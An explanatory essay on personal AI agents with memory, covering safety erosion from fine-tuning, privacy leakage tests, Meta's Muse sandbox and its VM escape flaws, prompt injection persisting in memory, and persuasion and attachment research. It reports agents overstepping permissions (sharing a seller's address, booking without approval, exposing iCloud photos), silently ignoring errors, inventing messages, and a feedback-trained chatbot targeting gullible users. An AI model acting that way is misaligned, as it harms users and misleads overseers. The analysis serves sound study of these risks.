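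### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Software can leave a memory out of the context, but an adapter affects every request. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from earlier safety training, which shaped the same weights that the adapter modifies. Training on Ruth's emails adjusts the adapter only to predict her replies better, so nothing in that training corrects the adapter if it also makes the model less likely to refuse. Training on Ruth's replies may even weaken refusals, since she agrees to most of what her friends ask.

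Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their paper and three others for the claim that 100 harmless examples can severely damage it. But newer results for ordinary data are milder. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four small open models on harmless material such as maths problems and science questions, then sent the models 1,840 unsafe requests. When the training tasks had checkable answers, harmful responses generally became more common over the first one or two passes through the data and less common later. After five passes, the two largest models were about as safe as before, one was safer, and the smallest was less safe.

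Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe request with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on ordinary harmless data reduced safety only modestly, and argues that the risk depends on which behaviour the training changes as well as the content of the data.

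The kind of text also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tend to weaken safety most. Ruth's short emails contain little of that. But a system that updates her adapter briefly every week might repeatedly stop at the stage of training where refusals are weakest. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used task data rather than private messages in their experiments, so their results do not establish how large the effect would be for her.

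Narrow training can also change behaviour far from the original task, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training a personal agent's adapter on emails could likewise change more than the emails it writes, so developers should test its other behaviour too.

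It is harder to assume that training on a user's data would produce results as severe as those. The code was deliberately bad, and each example showed an assistant harming the person it was supposed to help. Most people's messages contain nothing similar. Data from someone who regularly deceives customers would be closer to the data in the experiment, but it is uncertain how much of it would be needed to change an agent's behaviour towards other people or on other subjects.

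A developer can also repair an adapter after training. SafeLoRA, a method Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, compares a model's weights before and after the training that made it a safe assistant. The difference gives a set of directions associated with safe behaviour. If the adapter's changes depart too far from these directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of each change that lies along them. It needs no user data or further training, which would suit a developer with a million adapters. But it could also remove some of what the adapter learned about the user.

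### When knowing the user makes answers safer

A user might ask, "Should I leave my partner of 5 years even though I still love them?" Advice that suits a calm person with money and close friends could be dangerous for someone who is isolated and in despair. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues tested six models on 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. The models' answers had an average safety rating of 2.8 out of 5 when they were given only the question, and 4.0 when they were also given the user's background.

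The safety rating combined attention to risk, empathy and how well the answer fitted the person's situation. The last criterion directly rewards personalisation, so part of the gain comes from how the researchers defined safety. Still, a doctor or debt adviser would also want to know about the person's situation. An agent that asked the user an average of 2.7 well-chosen questions improved safety scores by up to 31.6 per cent, so the benefit does not require years of private messages.

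*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit from telling models about the user. The researchers collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge that knew nothing about the user rated the advice 5 out of 7 for safety. When the judge learned that the user was highly vulnerable, for example through illness, debt and isolation, the rating fell to 3. Putting up to five facts about the user in the question improved the advice by less than one point. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts or test products with memory. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) also found that models with access to a user's profile often failed to adjust their answers to that person's risks, although reasoning step by step helped.

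These results are compatible with the harm in PRISK, which uses similar profiles, because a person's debts are relevant to advice about a loan but not to the definition of GDP. They are harder to reconcile with intent legitimation, because either result can occur with the same subject. In tests by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests about self-harm when it had no memory of the user, and to 20 to 40 per cent when it had memories of the user's everyday life. Those memories made the user more familiar but did not necessarily reveal that the person was at risk.

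The facts that would best protect a vulnerable user are also among the most sensitive. For instance, Claude does not remember health information by default, so it may not know that a user mentioned a reason for caution months ago. Storing more of this information would help only if the model used it properly.

A developer could try a rule that personal facts may make an agent more cautious but never less. The agent could then take account of a user's depression without treating a love of hiking as a reason to be less careful. The rule would disadvantage people with good reasons for unusual questions, such as a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets the same answer as a stranger.

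## How personal agents leak data and overstep permissions

Ruth's agent can give her safer advice if it knows about her health, but that information could harm her if it reached her employer. In tests, leading models of 2025 often revealed personal details to the wrong recipient, and the model that leaked least also left out more than half of the details it should have shared. Developers therefore add controls outside the model, such as permission prompts and programs that check outgoing data. These controls can keep an agent within the permissions its user has granted, but users can easily grant more than they realise.

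### When it is appropriate to share a fact

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on where it goes and why, rather than on whether the information itself is private or public. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) lists the factors that make a flow appropriate: the social roles of the people involved, the purpose and the norms of the setting.

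Suppose Ruth's agent is booking her a hospital scan for Tuesday morning. The hospital needs her date of birth and a list of her medicines. Her manager needs to know only that she will be away, and the friends coming to dinner don't need to know about it at all. If the agent followed a rule never to share health information, it could not book the scan. But her manager would see the scan if the agent showed her calendar to anyone who asked when she was free.

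Without an agent, these facts are kept in separate places. The hospital can't read Ruth's work email and her employer can't read her family's messages, so many leaks are impossible even if nobody thinks about privacy. A personal agent reads all of these sources. When it writes to her manager, the details of the scan may be in the model's context, and the model's judgement may be all that keeps them out of the message.

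### Tests of what agents disclose

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured that judgement using ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal details each about subjects such as money, health and relationships. The model received all of one person's details in its context, along with about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. A detail could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

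The test produces two scores. Completeness is the average share of the necessary details that a model includes. The violation score starts from all the details that the model should withhold in at least one task, and gives the share that it reveals in a task where it should not. The researchers ran each task five times, because a leak that is unlikely on one run becomes more likely over several. If a detail has a probability p of leaking on each run, the probability that it leaks at least once in n runs is

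1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 per cent chance on each run, for example, the chance over five runs is 23 per cent.

| Model | Violations over five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Qwen3's score means that 69 per cent of the details in question had reached at least one wrong recipient by the end of all the tasks and runs. It is not the share of messages that leaked something.

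GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40, and to 25.1 per cent when it ran those 40 tasks five times. The figure would have stayed at 9.6 per cent if the same details had leaked on every run, and reached about 40 per cent if every detail had had the same independent chance of leaking each time. The actual figure is roughly halfway between the two, so some details were more likely to leak than others, but many leaks were due to chance. One message that leaks nothing is therefore weak evidence that the agent's next message won't leak anything either.

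GPT-5 was better at choosing the right subject than at choosing the right details within it. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it gave 82 per cent of the financial details the office needed, but over five runs it also revealed 14 per cent of the financial details it should have withheld. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

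GPT-5 also labelled what was appropriate, which may have raised its score. The researchers kept only the cases in which it gave the same label from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it, so the violations should be fairly clear. But a product that retrieves only a few records for each task would give the model fewer chances to leak data. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

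Training can improve or weaken a model's judgement about what to share. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a violation score of about 26 per cent after 48 tasks in CIMemories, and that a new training method kept the score below 5 per cent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to volunteer private memories, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Harmless training data can therefore weaken a model's discretion as well as its refusals, and a developer that trained personal adapters would need to test for both.

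CIMemories covers written messages, but an agent can also leak personal data by entering too much of it into a form. AgentDAM, a 2025 test by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, checks whether agents that operate websites use only the personal data a task requires. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that agents also leaked data in AgentDAM's realistic, multi-step tasks.

The newest results come from *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), which compared several systems for storing an agent's memories while keeping the agent the same. A system could score well on tests of useful memory and still do badly on privacy. Rules limiting what the system passed to the agent reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful. *HEAMS* still argues that the memory system should enforce such rules, because an agent will use whatever information helps it finish its task. The tests covered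 only conversations, so it is uncertain how well the rules would work for an agent that books travel or fills in forms.

### Muse's isolated machine and Sentinel

Meta designed Muse assuming that the agent will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes control what it reads. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user's virtual machine has two separate parts. One contains the agent, its tools and the user's working files, and the other contains the passwords and safety programs. Even if the agent gains full administrator rights in its own part, it has no such rights in the other.

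Everything the agent sends out goes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. According to the technology site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel allows an action if an existing policy authorises it and otherwise asks the user. Other models check the main model's input and output for signs of an attack.

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for Ruth's agent to send her bank password to a stranger. The agent never sees the real password, so it can't send it. If it tried to send her bank statements instead, Sentinel should find no policy covering the stranger and would ask Ruth. But if the instructions led the agent to choose a worse restaurant on a booking site she had already approved, Sentinel might have no reason to stop it.

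The virtual machine's isolation was also flawed. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several security flaws in the weeks before the release. An agent that escapes its virtual machine can interact with the system that runs it or with other users' machines. At least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Meta began an urgent effort to fix the flaws on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch.

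A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler adds that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual. Meta offers up to $300,000 to anyone who finds another escape.

On the day Muse launched, Katie Paul of Reuters described posts by Meta employees who had been testing it. One had asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another had told it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them.

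Some testers were very happy with Muse, including one who used it throughout a three-week honeymoon. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had allowed it to "hit the minimum bar".

### The sale of Matt Robb's keyboard

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Within a day, a stranger turned up outside his house late at night to buy it. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and given out his home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

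He later learned that the disclosure happened because he had granted Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

Muse also wrongly suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment, and contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. He and the buyer made amends. He disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again. He pointed out that the stranger could have turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

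Sellers often give buyers a pickup address, so contextual integrity does not rule out the disclosure itself. But a seller would normally choose a time first and make sure to be at home. Robb meant to let Muse use his account, but the permission also let it close a sale, reveal where he lived and say on his behalf where he was. Sentinel, as SiliconANGLE describes it, might not have intervened, because it looks for policies such as a standing permission.

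The price error should be easier to prevent. Robb had given Muse a price, and a simple program outside the model could block any lower offer without understanding the conversation. A false statement such as "I'm here" is harder to catch because the program would have to know where Robb was.

### Why approval prompts fail

A permission prompt protects users only if they can predict what their answer will allow. Robb answered a question about access to his Marketplace profile, probably without realizing that his answer could lead to a late-night visitor. He might have refused if he had read in the prompt that Muse could sell his things and give buyers his address without asking again.

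Asking for permission more often can make users pay less attention to each request, as Anthropic found with Claude Code, its programming agent. Users approved about 93 per cent of requests, though that figure alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it.

Permissions on a phone or computer can be even harder to interpret. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on the messaging app Signal. She did not remember giving it access to other apps. A colleague replied that his Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but a notification can show the text.

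Reuters worked with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to check whether Muse could read Signal messages. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse read them through notifications on an Android phone, and through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that Android users must opt in to notification access and that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). The default the colleague found may therefore never have reached ordinary users. But the columnist Jason Aten, who does not work for Meta, also reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac. Meta replied that he would have had to turn on two settings, and he said he had not. In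 October, Apple announced new controls on agents' access to Mac data, citing access without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

Other employees complained that their agents had acted without being asked. One agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another interrupted a conversation about fishing weather to give its user two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the balances were someone else's. A member of Meta's AI division blamed built-in prompts that push Muse to contact users between sessions, and said the model appeared to invent messages in response.

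Ma writes that the messages were confirmed to be made up, while Constantin writes that Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. Meta's explanation is plausible, but someone who receives a stranger's bank balance cannot check it, because that would require searching other users' records.

### An experiment on when an agent should ask

An agent could ask less often but at better times. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 450 people in the United States in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. Each participant supplied real personal information, and an agent then spoke for them in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. The information included things the participant did not want the others in the chat to know.

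One version of the agent needed approval for every message, while another sent everything by itself. A third sent most messages by itself but asked for approval when a second model detected sensitive information. Some agents had all the information about the participant, some had only what was not sensitive, and some had none.

People whose agent had all their information worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less. Both effects were smaller when the agent asked for approval only at risky moments. People with this kind of agent also felt more in control than those who approved every message, even though they had fewer chances to intervene. The researchers suggest that constant approval requests tire people and shift the work of spotting problems onto them.

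The evidence that people also spot more leaks is weaker. Among participants whose agent had all their information, 68 per cent of those it consulted only at risky moments noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved every message and 58 per cent of those who approved none. With 50 people in each group, the results differed by at most five people, which could easily be due to chance. Even in the best group, about a third of the participants missed the leak.

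The method also depends on how accurate its detector is. The one in the experiment raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 of the roughly 375 that contained sensitive information, or about one in six. A similar detector might have made Muse check with Robb before sharing his address. It would probably not have flagged the Airbnb booking, because the booking revealed no sensitive information. A detector for personal agents would also need to look for payments and promises.

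### People who never signed up

Ruth's agent stores information about Tom, Dana and Ruth's sister, none of whom agreed to it. Muse, a real product, does the same by keeping pages on its users' contacts. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that non-users cannot opt out.

A person could avoid this only by finding out which contacts let an agent read their messages and not writing to them. If 2 per cent of people connect their messages to an agent, and each decides independently, someone who writes to 100 people has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of writing to at least one who has connected an agent. In reality, friends tend to adopt the same products, so the chance would be lower for some people and higher for others.

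An agent can also break a confidence when no outsider has access to its files. Suppose Dana tells Ruth in a private message that she is applying for jobs elsewhere. Weeks later, their manager asks Ruth who could run a project in the spring. Ruth's agent drafts a reply recommending someone else and explaining that Dana may have left by then. Ruth allowed the agent to read her messages, but Dana trusted Ruth not to tell anyone at work, and no setting in Ruth's app records that. If Ruth skims the draft and approves it, their manager learns that Dana may be leaving.

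### Why deletion is hard

Dana might ask Ruth to delete the message, but deleting it from the chat log may leave the agent's notes intact. Telling the agent to forget what the message contained may also leave the original in the log, as TIME found with Muse. Muse's instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". Meta's assurance that users can make Muse forget specific things may be accurate for the notes, but this instruction makes it harder for users to discover that something remains in the log.

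The agent may also have turned Dana's message into an inference, such as "Dana is unlikely to be available in spring." A search for her name would find that note, but a search for "job" would not. Like the advice about Ruth's contracts, the note would survive unless the software had recorded its source. Data can also spread from one product to another. OpenAI lets users stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete information a dot has already received, Grantham-Philips reports. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told her there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

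If the developer trained an adapter on Ruth's messages, there may be no note to find. Each step of training changes the weights θ slightly, by an amount that depends on the current example and on the weights at that moment. In a simple version, the program trains on Dana's message x and then on the next message x′:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀; x)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(θ₁; x′)

L measures how badly the model predicts the message, ∇L shows how each weight affects that error, and η sets the size of the step. The second change is calculated from θ₁, which already includes the effect of Dana's message, so subtracting the first change would not give the weights that training without her message would have produced. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the weights from before the message and repeat the later training without it. This is much easier for a private adapter than for a shared one.

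The same calculation applies to a base model, which would be far more expensive to retrain. A developer can remove Dana's message from its stored training data, but this protects her only from future training. Muse users can opt out of Meta's training, but someone like Dana cannot, and opting out now would not change a model that Meta has already trained. Muse agents also send lessons to Meta without names, which protects people's privacy but makes it harder to match a lesson to a later deletion request.

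### How hostile text persists in memory

Anyone who can email Ruth can give her agent text to read. Security researchers call it prompt injection when that text contains instructions and the agent follows them as if they came from Ruth. In a chatbot without memory, the effect normally ends with the conversation. A personal agent may save the text, or a conclusion it drew from it, and load it weeks later for an unrelated task.

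The danger can grow if the software drops the source of a claim when it shortens its records. For example, it might first record a claim from a stranger's email as "An email states that Ruth prefers this travel company." If it later shortens this to "Ruth prefers this travel company", the claim looks like something Ruth said. Sentinel might not help if Ruth had already authorised bookings with that company.

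Goel and colleagues found that memory systems resisted hostile content better when they had rules about what to save, and also when they had rules about what to retrieve. They have not yet tested what happens when a system merges or summarises its records. If every record kept its source, the software could treat a stranger's email as information rather than as Ruth's wishes. The software would need to make exceptions, though, because an email from her sister might be the only evidence that Ruth has become a vegetarian.

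## How an agent that knows its user can influence that user

Ruth's agent can write to her at any time and learn from her replies which messages work, whereas a stranger who wants to influence her through the agent first has to get a message past its defences. In experiments, personal details have added little to an AI system's power to change political opinions, though they made a clear difference to one financial choice. The longest of these experiments lasted twelve weeks, far less than a personal agent might spend with its user.

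### How an agent learns which nudges work

A nudge is a message or design choice that steers people's behaviour but leaves them free to refuse. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to remind her every week to move £50 into her savings. The agent can send the reminder at breakfast or late in the evening. It tries one of these, observes whether she makes the transfer, records the result and adjusts the next reminder. A simple program would keep a success rate q for each kind of message and update it after every attempt:

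q ← q + (r − q) / n

Here r is 1 if the message worked and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of times the program has tried that kind of message. If Ruth makes the transfer after three of ten morning reminders and seven of ten evening ones, the estimated success rates are 0.3 and 0.7. The program could then send 90 per cent of its reminders in the evening and the rest in the morning, in case her habits change. If the estimates are right, her response rate rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

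Twenty reminders are weak evidence, though. If the time of day made no difference and Ruth responded to half of all reminders, a gap this large would still appear about one time in nine. A company could learn much faster by pooling results from many users.

The choice of r matters more than the formula. The program learns to help Ruth if r is 1 when she is later glad of the reminder, but it learns to sell to her if r is 1 when she buys something.

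Meta designed Muse to learn in roughly this way. TIME found that one of Muse's prompts contains the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Muse could revise such a note every night, when it analyses the day's conversations. Its agents also send Meta anonymised lessons, which can cover when nudges are most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another. The instructions are evidence of how Meta designed Muse, but they do not establish that its nudges have changed anyone's behaviour.

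Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built a more elaborate version for selling car insurance. To create their data, AI models played both the seller and 60 invented customers, who renewed their policies over about ten years. The seller had six strategies, including appeals to logic, to emotion and to the insurer's reputation. After strategy s, the probability of using strategy s′ next was

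π(s′) = W(s, s′) m(s′) / Σ W(s, k) m(k)

where the sum covers all six strategies k. The weight W reflects how well that step has worked with this customer before, and m measures how well the strategy suits the current conversation. An AI judge scored each exchange. If the average score over the last five turns was above 0.8, W rose by 0.005, and if it was below 0.4, W fell by the same amount. Suppose emotional and logical appeals both start with a weight of 0.20 and suit the conversation equally well. After 20 high-scoring emotional appeals, that weight is 0.30, and the seller makes three emotional appeals for every two logical ones.

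MERIT also keeps a written library of what worked on each customer and why. It adds the relevant entries to the model's context, so the model's weights don't need to change. With two models, its answers scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, higher than those of other memory systems. But the customers were largely simulated, and real customers might not buy more insurance.

In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a benign feedback loop in a field experiment in Beijing. They sent 233 students weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use for five weeks. For one group, an agent added suggestions, which it rewrote each week to reflect the student's profile, recent usage, earlier suggestions and comments. These students used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room each day than students who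 received only a text report, and their saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. The effect on hot water was smaller and could have been due to chance. Since the other students received no suggestions, generic advice might have worked just as well.

The loop becomes dangerous when r measures the user's approval and some users approve of harmful answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a simulation in which a therapy chatbot was trained on user feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were gullible or overdependent, the model learned to recognise them from their earlier messages and give them harmful answers, while behaving normally with everyone else. A test with typical users would miss the problem. In a fleet with 10 million users, 2 per cent would be 200,000 people.

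### Whether personal details make arguments more persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

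That figure combines the effects of the personal facts and of replacing a person with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-4 without the facts, the odds were 48.7 per cent higher, but the margin of error ran from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher, so the facts may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all. The difference was not statistically significant. The original article reported that it was, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and corrected the claim in their *Author Correction*.

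A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tested putting personal information in the prompt, fine-tuning models on personalised conversations, and using a reward model to choose the most persuasive answer for each person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

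Other changes had larger effects than personalisation. A basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. A reward model trained for persuasion added 2.3 points to open models but only about 0.6 to the leading commercial ones, not much more than personalisation did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

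The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the margin of error in the debates includes small effects. The conversations also differed. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, which left little room for the facts and evidence that made the models in the larger study persuasive. People in the larger study also talked to the model for seven turns on average, and may have revealed enough about their views for any model to respond to them.

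Personal details seem to matter more when they bear on the decision. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with an AI model and ranked them again. None of the three was clearly best, and the model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When the model fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 71 of 120 people (59.2 per cent) reconsidered their ranking, compared with 42 of 120 (35.0 per cent) when it did not. The evidence and the recommendation were the same in both cases. Adapting the model's tone to the participant's personality made no reliable difference.

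*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found the reverse. Its 407 participants read about an invented city that was planning flood barriers, and an assistant argued against the budget that experts recommended. The assistant was less persuasive when it explained its points through the participant's work, studies or hobbies than when it explained them plainly. Adding a warm tone removed the disadvantage but did not make the personalised explanations more persuasive than the plain ones. Unlike a person's attitude to risk, which is a reason to prefer one investment to another, an analogy from their hobby gives them no reason to reject a flood budget. The assistant also told participants that it was using their background, which may have put them off.

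An agent could also try to resemble its user. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK discussed a controversial subject with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. The researchers made the model extroverted or introverted and told it which side to take. Matching its personality to the participant's had little effect, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

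Matching opinions had a stronger effect. People found a model that shared their view more competent, trustworthy and persuasive, but their opinions changed more after they talked to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be statistical, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Still, this suggests that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In the investment experiment, participants whose rankings changed more also did not rate the model as more correct or trustworthy. A developer that checked only its users' ratings could therefore miss a large effect on their decisions.

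An agent could also earn trust through sycophancy on most subjects and then disagree with the user on the one that mattered to its developer. These results suggest this strategy, but neither experiment tested it.

### Persuasion over weeks of ordinary use

Most of these participants talked to an unfamiliar model because a researcher had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to daily life. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. They asked participants who already used another AI product to bring a description of their preferences from it, so that the new chatbot would have some information about them from the start.

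After four weeks, the researchers told one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per session. Over eight weeks, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

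The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small. The chatbot was more persuasive in a separate test where the researchers paid people to discuss social media. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

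This is reassuring about chatbots that wait for the user to raise a subject, but a personal agent has more opportunities to influence its user. Meta promotes Muse as an agent that suggests ideas and proactively helps people meet their goals, so an unprompted message about a purchase or a plan would not seem out of place. The experiment also had no comparison version without personal information about users, so it does not measure how much the chatbot's knowledge of them contributed. An agent that books restaurants itself may also influence where its user eats without changing the user's opinion.

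### Attachment and dependence

Meta instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases. According to TIME, Meta also tells Muse that it is not a chatbot and that "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never call itself "AI", and it should avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or is not human. People who have installed Muse know that it is software, but they will hear fewer reminders. As with the nudges, the instructions do not show how attached users become.

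In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested similar behaviour on 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user.

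People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People who talked to these versions reported feeling sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the sadness increased mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were more appealing than extreme ones, so a company that aimed for popularity would probably not choose the most extreme behaviour.

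Memory made much less difference than the model's manner. Access to earlier chats did not make the model more engaging or likeable. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model had summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile from a long survey, and a third group's had neither. People felt closer to the model as the days passed, at about the same rate in all three groups. In a test of over-reliance, neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the third group.

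Other differences were smaller. People whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they disclosed rose faster. These results come from exploratory analyses and need repeating. By the end of the week, people in the memory group were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the survey group were not. The researchers suggest that a model that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more human and can more easily take a friend's place. But the group without personalisation became less comfortable too, so memory cannot be the main cause.

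Averages can also hide a minority who become dependent. *The User-In-Context Framework*, a 2026 review, reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start and felt more drawn to it socially became more dependent. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines interviews and chats from users of AI companions and records 25 instances of emotional dependence alongside harm to the relationship or the user's feelings. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI companion because there seemed to be no one else. Such cases can't establish whether the companion made people lonelier or lonely people were more likely to use it.

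### Whose goals the agent serves

Suppose Ruth's phone breaks and she tells her agent to buy the latest model for £900 on credit. In the spring, she told it she was saving to take three months off work. One shop pays the agent's developer a commission. The credit form asks for Ruth's income, and she would like the agent to overstate it. What the agent should do depends on whose goal it serves.

| Goal | What the agent would do |
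|---|---|
| Ruth's stated wish | Buy the £900 phone |
| Ruth's long-term interest | Mention her savings and a £300 phone, then let her decide |
| The developer's revenue | Choose the shop that pays a commission |
| Society's rules | Refuse to overstate her income |

In 2024, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues published a long account of what AI assistants owe to users and others. They define an assistant as an agent that plans and acts for its user in line with the user's expectations. MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises the risks they identify, which include assistants that conflict with society's interests or impose values on other people. On this account, Ruth's wishes matter a great deal, but they do not entitle the agent to lie to a lender.

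The list also includes assistants that influence users to benefit developers or third parties. A developer can charge Ruth for the agent without creating a conflict of interest, because she knows the price and can refuse to pay it. But a hidden commission gives the agent a reason to recommend a shop that is worse for her.

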